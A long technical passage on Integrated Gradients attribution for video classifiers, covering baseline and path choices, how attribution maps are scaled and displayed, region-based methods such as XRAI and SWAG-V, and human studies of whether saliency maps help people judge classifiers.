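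A baseline of zeros is often a uniform clip in the average colour, usually a dull grey, rather than a black one. This is because software usually subtracts the average of each colour channel over the training data before a clip enters the network, and it may also divide by the standard deviation. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), for example, centred their frames on the channel averages in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*. If a channel has an average brightness of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes (0 − 0.4)/0.25 = −1.6, while 0 stands for a brightness of 0.4. With such a baseline, the attribution map misses grey objects instead of black ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes its baseline as both a black image and a zero tensor, which are the same only if the zeros go in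 before this normalisation.

The average colour is one version of a dataset-mean baseline. Another is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training clips, which is blurry and perhaps a little greener at the bottom if the dataset contains many sports fields. Both use average values to represent absence, so a grey road in average light gets almost no attribution, even if the network uses it to recognise cycling.

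Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a maximum-distance baseline, which replaces each value with 0 or 1, whichever is farther away, so that no pixel matches the baseline and gets zero attribution as a result. But this turns a dark player on a bright court into a bright player on a dark court who makes the same movements, so the baseline still contains much of the information it should lack.

A blurred baseline removes fine detail but barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so those pixels tend to get little credit. On video, it can also preserve signs of motion. Blurring each frame separately turns a runner into a smudge that still crosses the track. If the network recognises running from the smudge, it gives the baseline a high score, and IG has only a small score difference to divide among the pixels. Blurring across frames as well would smear the runner into a streak but leave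 the stationary background recognisable.

A random noise baseline treats absence as a lack of recognisable structure. A pixel that happens to be close to its baseline value gets almost no attribution, so the map changes with each random draw. Averaging the maps from several draws reduces this variation. In a clip, however, independent noise in each frame also makes the baseline flicker. For the brightening detector, a random baseline of (0.1, 0.8) brightens by as much as the clip does, so the attributions shrink to −0.1 and 0.1. Using the same noise in every frame would avoid the flicker.

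### Averaging over real clips

Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, uses real training examples as baselines and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The software draws a random clip $x'$ from a collection of baseline clips $D$ and a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It computes the gradient at that mixture of $x'$ and the input, multiplies it by the difference between the two clips, and averages the results over many draws. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score over $D$. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws and found that this sum converged to its correct value more slowly than IG's did with the same number of gradients, because the result varies with the choice of baseline as well as the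 position on the path.

A black puck now gets credit, since few other clips are black in the same place at the same moment. Whatever is typical of $D$ is treated as absent, so choosing a baseline means choosing a dataset. If $D$ covers all sports, a tennis court can count towards "tennis". If it contains only tennis clips, most baselines also have a court, and the map mainly shows how this clip differs from other tennis clips.

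*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background, possibly because backgrounds in unrelated pictures differ greatly, which makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ large. Even a small, erratic gradient then yields a noticeable attribution.

### Can a test choose the baseline?

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in each map with either the average colour or blurred versions, and recorded how far the logit of the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training images or from uniform noise outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, so a baseline may do well partly because the test removes pixels in the same way that the baseline represents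 missing ones.

In a second test, they replaced the pixels in a box around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than a map of random noise, perhaps because the main object in a photograph is usually near the middle. They did not pick a best baseline. The tests also had limitations: the blur widths were somewhat arbitrary, all methods got 500 samples although some need more than others, and the altered photographs were unlike the network's training data.

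Choosing the map that looks best doesn't work either. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after changing the top left corner of each image so that its brightness encoded the digit. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

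In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue for choosing the baseline from the input alone. Sundararajan and colleagues had advised checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero, but Cui and Fan reply that a natural zero for the input, such as a black image, rarely produces a natural zero for the output. When they gave a black image to DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, it still returned boxes and class scores, and finding an input that produces a box with all its coordinates at 0 is nearly impossible. They would allow any baseline that suits the user's question, with an all-zero image as the default, and would always read the map as an explanation of the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

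This reading is correct, because completeness holds whatever the baseline's score is. Reporting the baseline's score beside the map would keep people from mistaking the map for an account of the clip's own score. Their case for the default is weaker. They say that people and models both perceive images relative to zero, but they support this with analogies instead of an experiment. They also equate zero with black, but zero may not be black after normalisation.

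Cui and Fan also propose replacing tests that remove pixels with a measure they call attribution error, which is the completeness gap. On 1,194 photographs, IG applied to the features from DETR's encoder had an error of 0.50 for class logits, compared with 15.8 for ODAM, which uses a single gradient. They concede that the two methods have different baselines, so the comparison isn't strictly fair.

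Attribution error only shows whether the calculation used enough steps, so it can't be used to choose a baseline. It is 0 for all five maps of the brightening detector, and it would also be 0 for a map that assigned the whole score difference to one arbitrary pixel. Cui and Fan have the same problem when they compare maps computed from different layers of the same network. The maps look very different but have small errors, and Cui and Fan conclude that all of them are reasonable.

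### Separating motion from appearance

For video, unlike photographs, the baseline can be one frame of the clip repeated for its entire length. This removes all change over time but keeps the scene. Pixels that match the repeated frame get an attribution of 0, so a motionless tennis court is blank in the map. The frame that was repeated gets 0 everywhere, since it is identical to the baseline.

In the first section, two detectors had maps that marked the same spots, even though one responded to rightward motion, $L_1R_2 - R_1L_2$, and the other to the presence of a bright object, $L_1 + R_1 + L_2 + R_2$. Their maps differ when the baseline is the first frame repeated throughout the clip. In this frozen clip, the object stays on the left, so $L_1 = L_2 = 1$. The motion detector's score rises from 0 for the frozen clip to 1 for the real one, and IG gives the entire increase to $R_2$. The presence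 detector scores 2 on both clips. IG gives −1 to $L_2$ and 1 to $R_2$, and their total of 0 correctly shows that motion added nothing to the score.

With a real classifier, computing the difference between the two scores takes only two forward passes and doesn't require an attribution map. The difference is a useful check on any claim that the network recognised an action by its movement. But it can depend on which frame is frozen, and a perfectly still clip may be unlike the training data.

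There is no known published test of IG with a frozen-frame baseline. The closest work uses frozen frames with other attribution methods. *MoCKEFA* (2026) replaces removed frames with frozen ones and assigns credit to frames using Shapley values. It reports that freezing is more intuitive and gives qualitatively better results than other replacements.

In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions for Explainable Activity Recognition*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to split a relevance map into appearance and motion parts. They used deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, on a 3D convolutional network. After mapping the whole clip, they made a still clip from each frame by repeating it, mapped the still clip for the same class, and subtracted the result from the frame's original map. The remainder was their estimate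 of the relevance due to motion. They repeated frames rather than padding with black ones because a sudden cut to black would introduce false motion.

In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene. After the subtraction, positive values remained on his head and torso, mostly at the highest and lowest points of the exercise, while the metal frame, the background and a watermark turned negative. The network also misclassified still frames from the clip, labelling four of them "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and, twice, "clean and jerk". The paper shows two clips, reports similar results for others, and calls the method an approximation.

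A year later, Hiley and colleagues criticised this approach. The negative values show that subtraction doesn't split the original map into two true parts, the network had never seen still clips in training, and the computation required grows with the number of frames. Their 2020 method works on the finished map instead. It measures how sharply each attribution changes from one frame to the next and keeps only places where the change exceeds four standard deviations. They tested it on 1,010 videos with three attribution methods. They didn't test it with IG, but the filter would run on an IG map too.

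To check the results, they computed optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames, and measured what share of the highlighted pixels were moving. The filter raised this share from 27.8% to 41.1% with deep Taylor decomposition and from 28.2% to 36.1% with Grad-CAM. This shows that the filter removes still regions, but not that the network used the motion in the regions that remain, since an attribution can change between frames for other reasons, such as an object turning towards the camera.

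The filter kept 10.5% of the total relevance in the deep Taylor maps and 2.6% in the Grad-CAM maps. Hiley and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on context. But a threshold this strict would discard most of nearly any map, and they recommend tuning it for each task, so these percentages don't measure how much the network relied on motion. Tests that don't start from a map support their conclusion better. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), researchers who compared pairs of videos with the same static or dynamic content found that most models and datasets favour static information.

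### The clips between the baseline and the input

IG also computes gradients at intermediate clips that no camera would produce. With a black baseline, these are dimmed copies of the input. With a frozen-frame baseline, they are double exposures in which a moving ball appears faintly in two places. Expected Gradients blends the input with an unrelated clip. Because the network learned from ordinary footage, its gradients on such mixtures may be erratic, but IG still adds them to the map.

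Most of the attribution can come from the early part of the path. By completeness, the attributions accumulated up to any point on the path add up to the rise in score up to that point. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted this for photographs, the score rose quickly and then flattened, and the largest gradients occurred close to the baseline. If 90% of the rise in a tennis logit happens by $\alpha = 0.2$, then 90% of the map's total comes from clips with less than a fifth of their normal brightness.

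Several methods therefore replace the straight line with another path. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. The intermediate images look like out-of-focus photographs, which are more natural than very dark images. Standard IG with a blurred baseline instead superimposes the blurred and sharp images along a straight line. Li and colleagues, who also ran Blur IG on video, describe it only as IG with blurred frames in place of black ones. Because the path depends on the image and not on the network, Blur IG keeps completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. It may give interchangeable pixels different attributions, because two pixels with the same start and end values can take different values in between if their neighbours differ. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also observes that Blur IG's maps concentrate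 on the outlines of objects.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Guided IG, a method whose path depends on the network. At each step, it changes the pixels with the smallest gradients and leaves the others for later, so the path avoids regions where the score fluctuates sharply. In an example with a flower pot, its map had less noise outside the pot than IG's. The attributions still add up to the score difference, but linearity can fail, because a combination of two networks may follow a different path from either one. Guided IG must also compute its path step by step, whereas IG can process all its intermediate clips at once.

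Manifold-based methods are meant to keep every intermediate image realistic. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs images from them. Enhanced IG follows a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input, while Manifold IG follows the shortest curve between them, with distances adjusted for the shape of the code space. Both compute the classifier's gradients on the images reconstructed along the path. Applying these methods to video would require a generative model of whole clips. If that model reconstructs the input imperfectly, the attributions add up to the score of the reconstruction rather than that of the actual clip, unless the method corrects for the difference.

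*Spectral Integrated Gradients* compares these methods with its own on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The scores below, where higher is better, measure how much the classifier's confidence changes when software adds or removes pixels in the order a map ranks them.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
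| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The manifold-based methods barely differ from IG here, despite their more realistic images. Blur IG does much better, but it changes both the baseline and the path, so the table can't show which change helped.

### Two new paths from 2026

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but start from many points on it. They draw a new baseline at random between the original one and the input, compute IG from there, and average over all such draws. They prove that for uniform draws this equals

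$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The extra factor $\alpha$ gives little weight to gradients near the baseline, where the clips are darkest. The method needs no random draws and computes no more gradients than IG. It keeps implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and symmetry but loses completeness in the usual sense, since the attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score along the path.

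Kamalov and colleagues report that random noise in the gradients causes only a third as much variance in the attributions. Their proof assumes that the noise at each point of the path is independent of the noise at every other point. To test the result, they added artificial noise to the gradients of three simple functions with three variables each. The variance fell to about a third in all of them, but they didn't test a trained network.

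The factor $\alpha$ shrinks the attributions as well as the noise. For the sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, one of the three test functions, it halves every attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its original value. The noise therefore grows by about 15% relative to the attributions. The method also brings back part of the saturation problem. For the saturating function in the previous section, Path-Sampled IG gives 0.25 instead of 1, because the score rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are low.

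Spectral IG reveals coarse structure first and fine detail later. For each colour channel, it treats the difference between input and baseline as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$, ordered from the largest strength $\sigma_k$ to the smallest. In a photograph, the strong patterns tend to capture large shapes and the weak ones texture and noise. The path is

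$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\phi_k$ rises from 0 to 1 and fades in the $k$-th pattern. A setting $\omega$ controls how long each fade-in lasts. At the recommended value of 0.4, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path and the faintest over roughly the last 40%. At $\omega = 1$, all the patterns appear together and the method is ordinary IG.

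Besides ImageNet, the tests covered photographs of pets and flowers. Spectral IG had the best combined score in seven of the nine pairings of dataset and network. Blur IG scored best in one of the other two, and SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates credit on few pixels, scored best in the other. Each map took about 16% longer to compute than with IG. The paper acknowledges that its ordering of patterns is optimal only for reconstructing the image from few patterns, which doesn't guarantee a faithful map.

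The paper also claims that Spectral IG keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, which is too strong. Completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance carry over, but IG's symmetry axiom does not. That axiom requires equal attributions for interchangeable pixels that have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The paper instead proves a symmetry for whole images. If flipping the image never changes the network's score, flipping the input and the baseline flips the map. For a counterexample to the pixel axiom, take a two-by-two image that is white except for a black pixel at the bottom right, with a black baseline, and let the score be the product of the two top pixels. These two pixels are interchangeable and have equal values, so IG gives 1/2 to each. Spectral IG with $\omega = 0.4$ gives about 0.28 to the left one and 0.72 to the right one.

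In the same example, the path brightens the black pixel to about 0.41 and then darkens it again. Spectral IG can therefore assign credit to a black pixel even with a black baseline, if the score depends on that pixel. This reduces the blind spot, but the credit comes from brightness levels that the pixel has in neither the input nor the baseline.

The published tests of both 2026 methods leave out video. Spectral IG would also require choosing how to decompose a clip, which isn't a single matrix. Decomposing each frame separately could make the same detail appear earlier in one frame than in the next, adding flicker to the intermediate clips. Alternatively, each frame could become a column of one large matrix. With a steady camera, the strongest pattern would then usually resemble the still background, so the path would show the background first and the movement afterwards.

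## Turning the scores into highlights over the video

An IG map of a 16-frame clip consists of 602,112 signed numbers. Software enlarges the map and merges, scales, smooths and colours its values before laying it over the footage. Most of these steps don't use the classifier, but they can change what a viewer concludes about it, since two programs can highlight different frames from the same numbers.

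### From the network's frames back to the footage

The scores apply to the clip the network received, which is usually smaller than the video on the screen. For example, software might shrink a 1920 × 1080 frame to 199 × 112 pixels and then cut out the central 112 × 112 square. This crop keeps 56% of the frame's width, so the other 44% has no scores. An overlay should mark the left and right edges as unscored, because a viewer may otherwise assume they didn't matter.

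Each score inside the crop covers a block of about 93 original pixels. If software enlarges the map by copying each score onto all 93 pixels without dividing by 93, the total becomes 93 times too large and completeness fails. Software can instead treat the shrinking and cropping as the first layer of the network. Both operations are linear, so a straight path between full-size clips stays straight after them, and the attributions of the original pixels add up to the correct score difference. However, the extra detail in this map comes from the original pixel values, which the network never received at that resolution.

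The same problem occurs over time, since frames the network never received have no scores. In *SWAG-V*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues used the central 16 frames of each test video, about half a second at 30 frames per second, so a map of those frames doesn't cover the rest of the video.

If the 16 frames are spread evenly over ten seconds, they are about 0.6 seconds apart, and the developer has to choose what to show in between. If each map stays on screen until the next scored frame, a moving ball leaves its highlight behind. Blending neighbouring maps makes the highlight fade out at the ball's old position and fade in at the new one, without following the ball between them. Showing an overlay only on the scored frames avoids displaying scores that were never computed, but makes the highlights flash on and off.

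### Merging the colours and handling the sign

Each pixel has separate attributions for red, green and blue. Sundararajan and colleagues add the three together, which preserves completeness but lets opposite contributions cancel. If red has +0.3, blue has −0.3 and green has 0, the sum is 0 and the pixel is not highlighted. Adding absolute values instead gives 0.6, which shows that the network did respond to the pixel's colour even though the net effect on the score was zero. However, absolute values no longer add up to the score difference, and their total can be many times larger.

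Many overlays then drop the sign of each score. For the brightening detector in the earlier sections, IG with a black baseline gave −0.2 to the first frame and 0.9 to the second. Keeping only positive values leaves 0 and 0.9, so the evidence against the label disappears. Taking absolute values gives 0.2 and 0.9, which shows evidence for and against the label in the same colour.

The order of the steps also affects the result. For the pixel with +0.3 and −0.3, dropping negative values before merging the colours leaves 0.3, while merging first leaves 0.

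### Scaling, and a timeline of importance

A screen has a limited range of colours, so software has to choose which score gets the strongest one. If one pixel scores 2.0 and no other exceeds 0.05, dividing every score by 2.0 leaves the rest at 2.5% strength or less, which is practically invisible. To avoid this, software often caps the scores at a percentile, such as the 99th. In a 16-frame clip with 200,704 pixels, about 2,007 pixels then share the strongest colour, whether they scored 0.05 or 2.0.

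Those 2,007 pixels would fill only 16% of one frame, so a single brief event could account for all of them. Capping each frame at its own 99th percentile instead gives every frame about 125 pixels in the strongest colour, including frames that barely affected the score.

Dividing by the largest value raises the same choice between frame and clip. Take two frames of four pixels each:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
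|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.40, 0.10, −0.10, 0 | 0.04, 0.01, −0.01, 0 |
| Scaled per frame | 1, 0.25, −0.25, 0 | 1, 0.25, −0.25, 0 |
| Scaled per clip | 1, 0.25, −0.25, 0 | 0.10, 0.025, −0.025, 0 |

Per-frame scaling makes the frames look identical, although the attributions in frame 1 are ten times as large as those in frame 2. Per-clip scaling preserves the difference, but frame 2 nearly disappears. Per-frame scaling is therefore suitable for showing where the evidence lies within a frame, and per-clip scaling for showing when it occurs.

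Neither makes the highlights comparable across clips. A clip that scores 0.05 above its baseline can look as vivid as one that scores 7.5 above it, and viewers can't see the difference unless the display includes the scale.

Some software instead rescales the scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. In frame 1, this turns −0.10 into 0 and 0 into 0.2, so a pixel that contributed nothing gets a faint highlight.

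Adding up the attributions within each frame gives a timeline of importance, which a program can graph under the video. The two frames above have sums of 0.40 and 0.04, or 91% and 9% of the total. If the software computes these sums before any capping or scaling, they add up to the clip's score difference. A frame with attributions of +0.5 and −0.5 has a sum of 0, so plotting the positive and negative totals separately helps. For frame 1, these totals are 0.50 and −0.10.

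The timeline also depends on the baseline. For the brightening detector, the choice of frozen frame determined which frame received all the attribution. A peak in the timeline therefore may not mark when the decisive event happened.

### Smoothing costs timing

Li and colleagues find gradient-based maps so noisy and sparse that the contributing regions don't stand out. Hartley and colleagues add that such maps often lack cohesion from one frame to the next. The maps then flicker when played as a video. Averaging each score with its neighbours in space and time reduces both problems.

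Spatial averaging can erase real structure. In the retinal maps of Sundararajan and colleagues, a blur as wide as a lesion would mix the positive scores on the lesion's rim with the negative scores inside it, which could hide the contrast.

Averaging attributions over neighboring frames makes highlights steadier but makes the timing of an event less clear. Suppose a racket hits a ball in the third of five frames, with attributions of 0, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0. A three-frame average turns these into 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the highlight appears before the hit and has a third of its original strength. The same average would turn flickering attributions of 0.6, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.6 into 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for the middle three frames, which is easier to watch. A wider window would strengthen both effects. When the network samples 16 frames from ten seconds, even a three-frame window spans 1.25 seconds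 of footage.

Averaging neighbouring maps at a fixed position on the screen leaves a trail behind a moving ball and marks the empty court ahead of it. Shifting the maps with optical flow before averaging them can keep the highlight on the ball, but errors in the estimated flow can move attribution to the wrong object.

### Thresholds and colours

Many displays hide weak scores. Hartley and colleagues used three kinds of threshold to turn maps into boxes. One is based on a pixel's scaled value, one on the mean, and one on energy, the share of the map's total that the selected pixels hold. The choice of threshold can determine whether a frame gets any highlight. In the two frames above, the positive attributions are 0.40, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01.

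- A cut at 20% of the largest value keeps 0.40 and 0.10, both in frame 1.
- A cut at twice the mean, counting the other four pixels as 0, keeps only 0.40.
- Keeping the strongest pixels until they hold 95% of the positive total keeps 0.40, 0.10 and 0.04, so frame 2 gets a highlight as well.

Sundararajan and colleagues published two kinds of display. For photographs of objects, they multiplied each pixel by its attribution, so unimportant areas turn dark and important ones remain visible. With a black baseline, this favours bright pixels twice, because the attribution is already the pixel's brightness times its average gradient. If two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and the same average gradient, their attributions are in the ratio 1 to 4, but their displayed brightnesses are in the ratio 1 to 16.

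"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows retinal photographs in grey, with positive attributions overlaid in green and negative ones in red. This preserves the sign of each attribution and separates the attributions from the brightness of the picture. But it hides the original colours, which the network may have used, and viewers with red-green colour blindness may be unable to tell positive from negative.

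According to *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), people read such displays by judging how well the coloured map aligns with the image. A map that aligns with an object is plausible but may still be unfaithful to the classifier. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) warns that users may misinterpret a map when it doesn't match the question they have in mind. A caption naming the target score, baseline, scale and treatment of negative values would reduce this ambiguity.

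### Scoring regions instead of pixels

Region methods give one score to a whole group of pixels. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) developed one such method, XRAI, for photographs. It builds its highlights from IG.

1. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels. Do this six times with different settings, so that small and large segments overlap.
2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it.
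3. Compute IG with a black baseline and again with a white one, and combine the two maps.
4. Start with an empty mask. For each remaining segment, add up the attributions of the pixels that aren't yet in the mask and divide by the number of those pixels.
5. Add the segment with the highest result to the mask. Repeat from step 4 until the mask covers the image or no segments remain.

Segments are ranked by the order in which they enter the mask, and a display can show the top 5% or 10% of the image's area. Dividing by area keeps large backgrounds from ranking high merely because of their size. A 100-pixel segment with a sum of 2 scores 0.02 per pixel, so it ranks above a 1,000-pixel segment with a sum of 5, which scores 0.005. The published results come from a variant of step 4 that includes the pixels already in the mask, although Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the version above can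 work better.

They turned to regions because IG can be unreliable for single pixels. In a two-pixel example, the score peaks when both pixels have a brightness of 127 out of 255 and takes random lower values elsewhere. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, but IG sometimes gives one of them an attribution of 0 because the path passes through distant brightness levels where the score is arbitrary. By completeness, the sum of the two attributions is still correct. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the individual attributions for "cat" had mixed signs, but their sum was positive inside the cat's box and negative inside the dog's.

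Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that using both black and white baselines gives every pixel an equal chance to contribute, because a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1. But attributions can be positive or negative, so those from the two baselines can cancel. If the score changes with a pixel's brightness $x$ at a constant rate $g$, the black baseline gives $xg$ and the white one gives $(x-1)g$. Their average is $(x-0.5)g$, the same as from a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels get zero attribution instead of black ones. In a real network, the gradients differ along the two paths, and the cancellation may be only partial. In their photograph of a black beetle, the combination did mark both dark and bright pixels.

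The method works with any way of producing the segments and attributions. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) replaces IG with other attribution methods, such as Expected Gradients, and displays the top 1% to 5% of regions in medical scans. For video, the method can use supervoxels as segments and count each one's pixels across all frames instead of measuring its area.

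A highlight on a supervoxel follows an object and keeps the same strength throughout, so it doesn't flicker, but it again loses information about timing. Suppose a supervoxel covers 100 pixels of a player in each of 16 frames, and its pixels score 0.02 in two of the frames and 0 in the rest. Its average score is 0.0025, so the player gets the same faint highlight in all 16 frames. Cutting supervoxels into shorter pieces would restore the timing but bring back some of the flicker.

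SWAG-V, the method of Hartley and colleagues, extends SWAG, an earlier method for still images, to video. It scores each region $R_i$ by averaging a gradient map $M$ over the region's pixels:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{p \in R_i} M_p .$$

The regions are superpixels that extend through time. An algorithm called SLIC lays out a grid of starting cells and assigns each pixel to a cell according to a distance that combines colour and position. One version of SWAG-V adds the gradients to this distance:

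$$D = \sqrt{\left(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$, $d_s$ and $d_g$ are the differences in colour, position and gradient. A smaller weight $w$ makes a difference count more. Hartley and colleagues chose $w_c = 20$ and $w_g = 9$, so a difference in gradient counts about 2.2 times as much as an equal difference in colour. The borders therefore depend partly on the classifier, whereas XRAI's segments depend only on the picture.

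Hartley and colleagues chose the number of regions by removing or restoring pixels in ranked order and recording the classifier's score. Many small regions worked better for removing pixels and a few large regions worked better for restoring them, so they compromised on 120 regions per clip. In a 16-frame clip, that is about 1,670 pixels per region, or roughly a 10-by-10 square in each frame if the region lasts the whole clip.

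SWAG-V gets its gradient map from guided backpropagation, which outperformed plain gradients and gradient times input in the paper's tests. The paper didn't test IG, though the averaging step would work with it. SWAG-V needs only one forward and one backward pass, and the version that includes gradients in its distance measure took 0.74 seconds per clip on R(2+1)D. IG with 50 steps would need 50 forward and 50 backward passes before the averaging.

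Region highlights can look more convincing than the evidence warrants. If the network relied on one patch of a player's shirt, a region method may spread the credit over the whole player and draw a neat outline around them. The outline comes largely from the segmentation, so it isn't evidence that the network recognised a person.

### Do highlights help people judge a classifier?

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) observes that people find IG maps sensible because the maps mark the regions they would look at themselves, and calls this a severe case of confirmation bias. Experiments with people should therefore measure what they can do with a map, not only whether they like it.

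In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. Most groups also saw a visual aid. For one group, this was a map from a network that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. A third of the images in the pool had correct labels, and another third contained small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

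| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday photographs, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another, but similar training photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the classifier-blind map. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps or training photographs than with confidence scores alone.

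Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. For everyday photographs, accuracy was 80.8% for the classifier with a confidence cutoff, 84.8% for people who saw confidence scores, and up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heatmap. But these heatmaps included the one made without using the classifier, so the gain may not come from information about the classifier.

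They had planned to include IG but dropped it after a pilot because its maps were too noisy to be useful. A region method such as XRAI might have worked better, but they didn't test one.

Maps can also make wrong answers persuasive. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, in 19 studies with 950 participants. On photographs of birds, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of the classifier's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones. In another task, participants saw four possible labels, each with a map, and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

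Kim and colleagues showed participants four heatmaps from BagNet, a network that builds its own heatmaps and always predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants could identify the prediction by finding the reddest map, and did so in 50.4% of cases when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it wasn't. If people struggle to compare totals by eye in still images, they may do no better with moving ones, and printing each frame's total beside the video could help.

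Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested IG and five other methods on 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. A control group saw maps that didn't depend on the classifier. The table divides each group's accuracy by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so values above 1 mean the maps helped.

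| Task | Control map | IG | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a bias (huskies and wolves) | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.20 (significant) | 1.34 (significant) |
| Learn an unfamiliar strategy (leaves) | 1.02 | 1.11 (significant) | 1.13 (significant) | 1.10 |
| Understand errors (two species of fox) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow. After the last training round, people who had seen IG maps predicted its output correctly 73.2% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The overall gain for IG wasn't statistically significant, but each group had only about 30 people. The overall gain was significant for the leaves, where people scored 85.3% with IG maps and 78.6% without maps after the last round. None of the methods helped people predict the classifier's output for the foxes.

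Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which regions influenced the classifier but not which features it used in them. Highlighting a fox's ears doesn't help much if the classifier is distinguishing two species with similar ears and relies on a detail of their shape. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This comparison covers only three datasets, which also differ in other ways. If the explanation is right, the problem could be worse for actions that differ mainly in movement, such as opening and closing a door.

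IG highlights have also helped people with text. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), participants tried to predict a language model's answers. Without explanations, they tended to give the correct answer instead of the model's. Highlights from IG and plain gradients both improved their predictions. Text may be an easier case than video, because a highlighted word shows both where the evidence is and what it is.

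The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes an experiment in which eye doctors graded retinal photographs using a model's predictions and IG heatmaps. This help made them more accurate than either unaided doctors or the model alone, but their accuracy fell for patients without the disease. The doctors may have mistaken coloured patches on healthy eyes for lesions, though the model's predictions could also have caused the drop.

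Recent studies are hard to compare because they measure different outcomes. Bilgiç et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, asked 200 people to guess an object's class from an explanation map and rate their trust in it. The guessing task favours maps that show a recognisable object. If a classifier recognised basketball from the scoreboard, a faithful map would highlight the scoreboard and lead people to the wrong guess. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, showed some groups saliency maps and asked participants after each decision whether the AI had influenced them. The accuracy of their answers depends on whether people know their own reasons.

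*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports a survey of students and research staff. A designer redrew all the maps in one visual style so that no method would be preferred for its colours. People with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, while people without it preferred ACE, which searches for concepts. The paper concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough.

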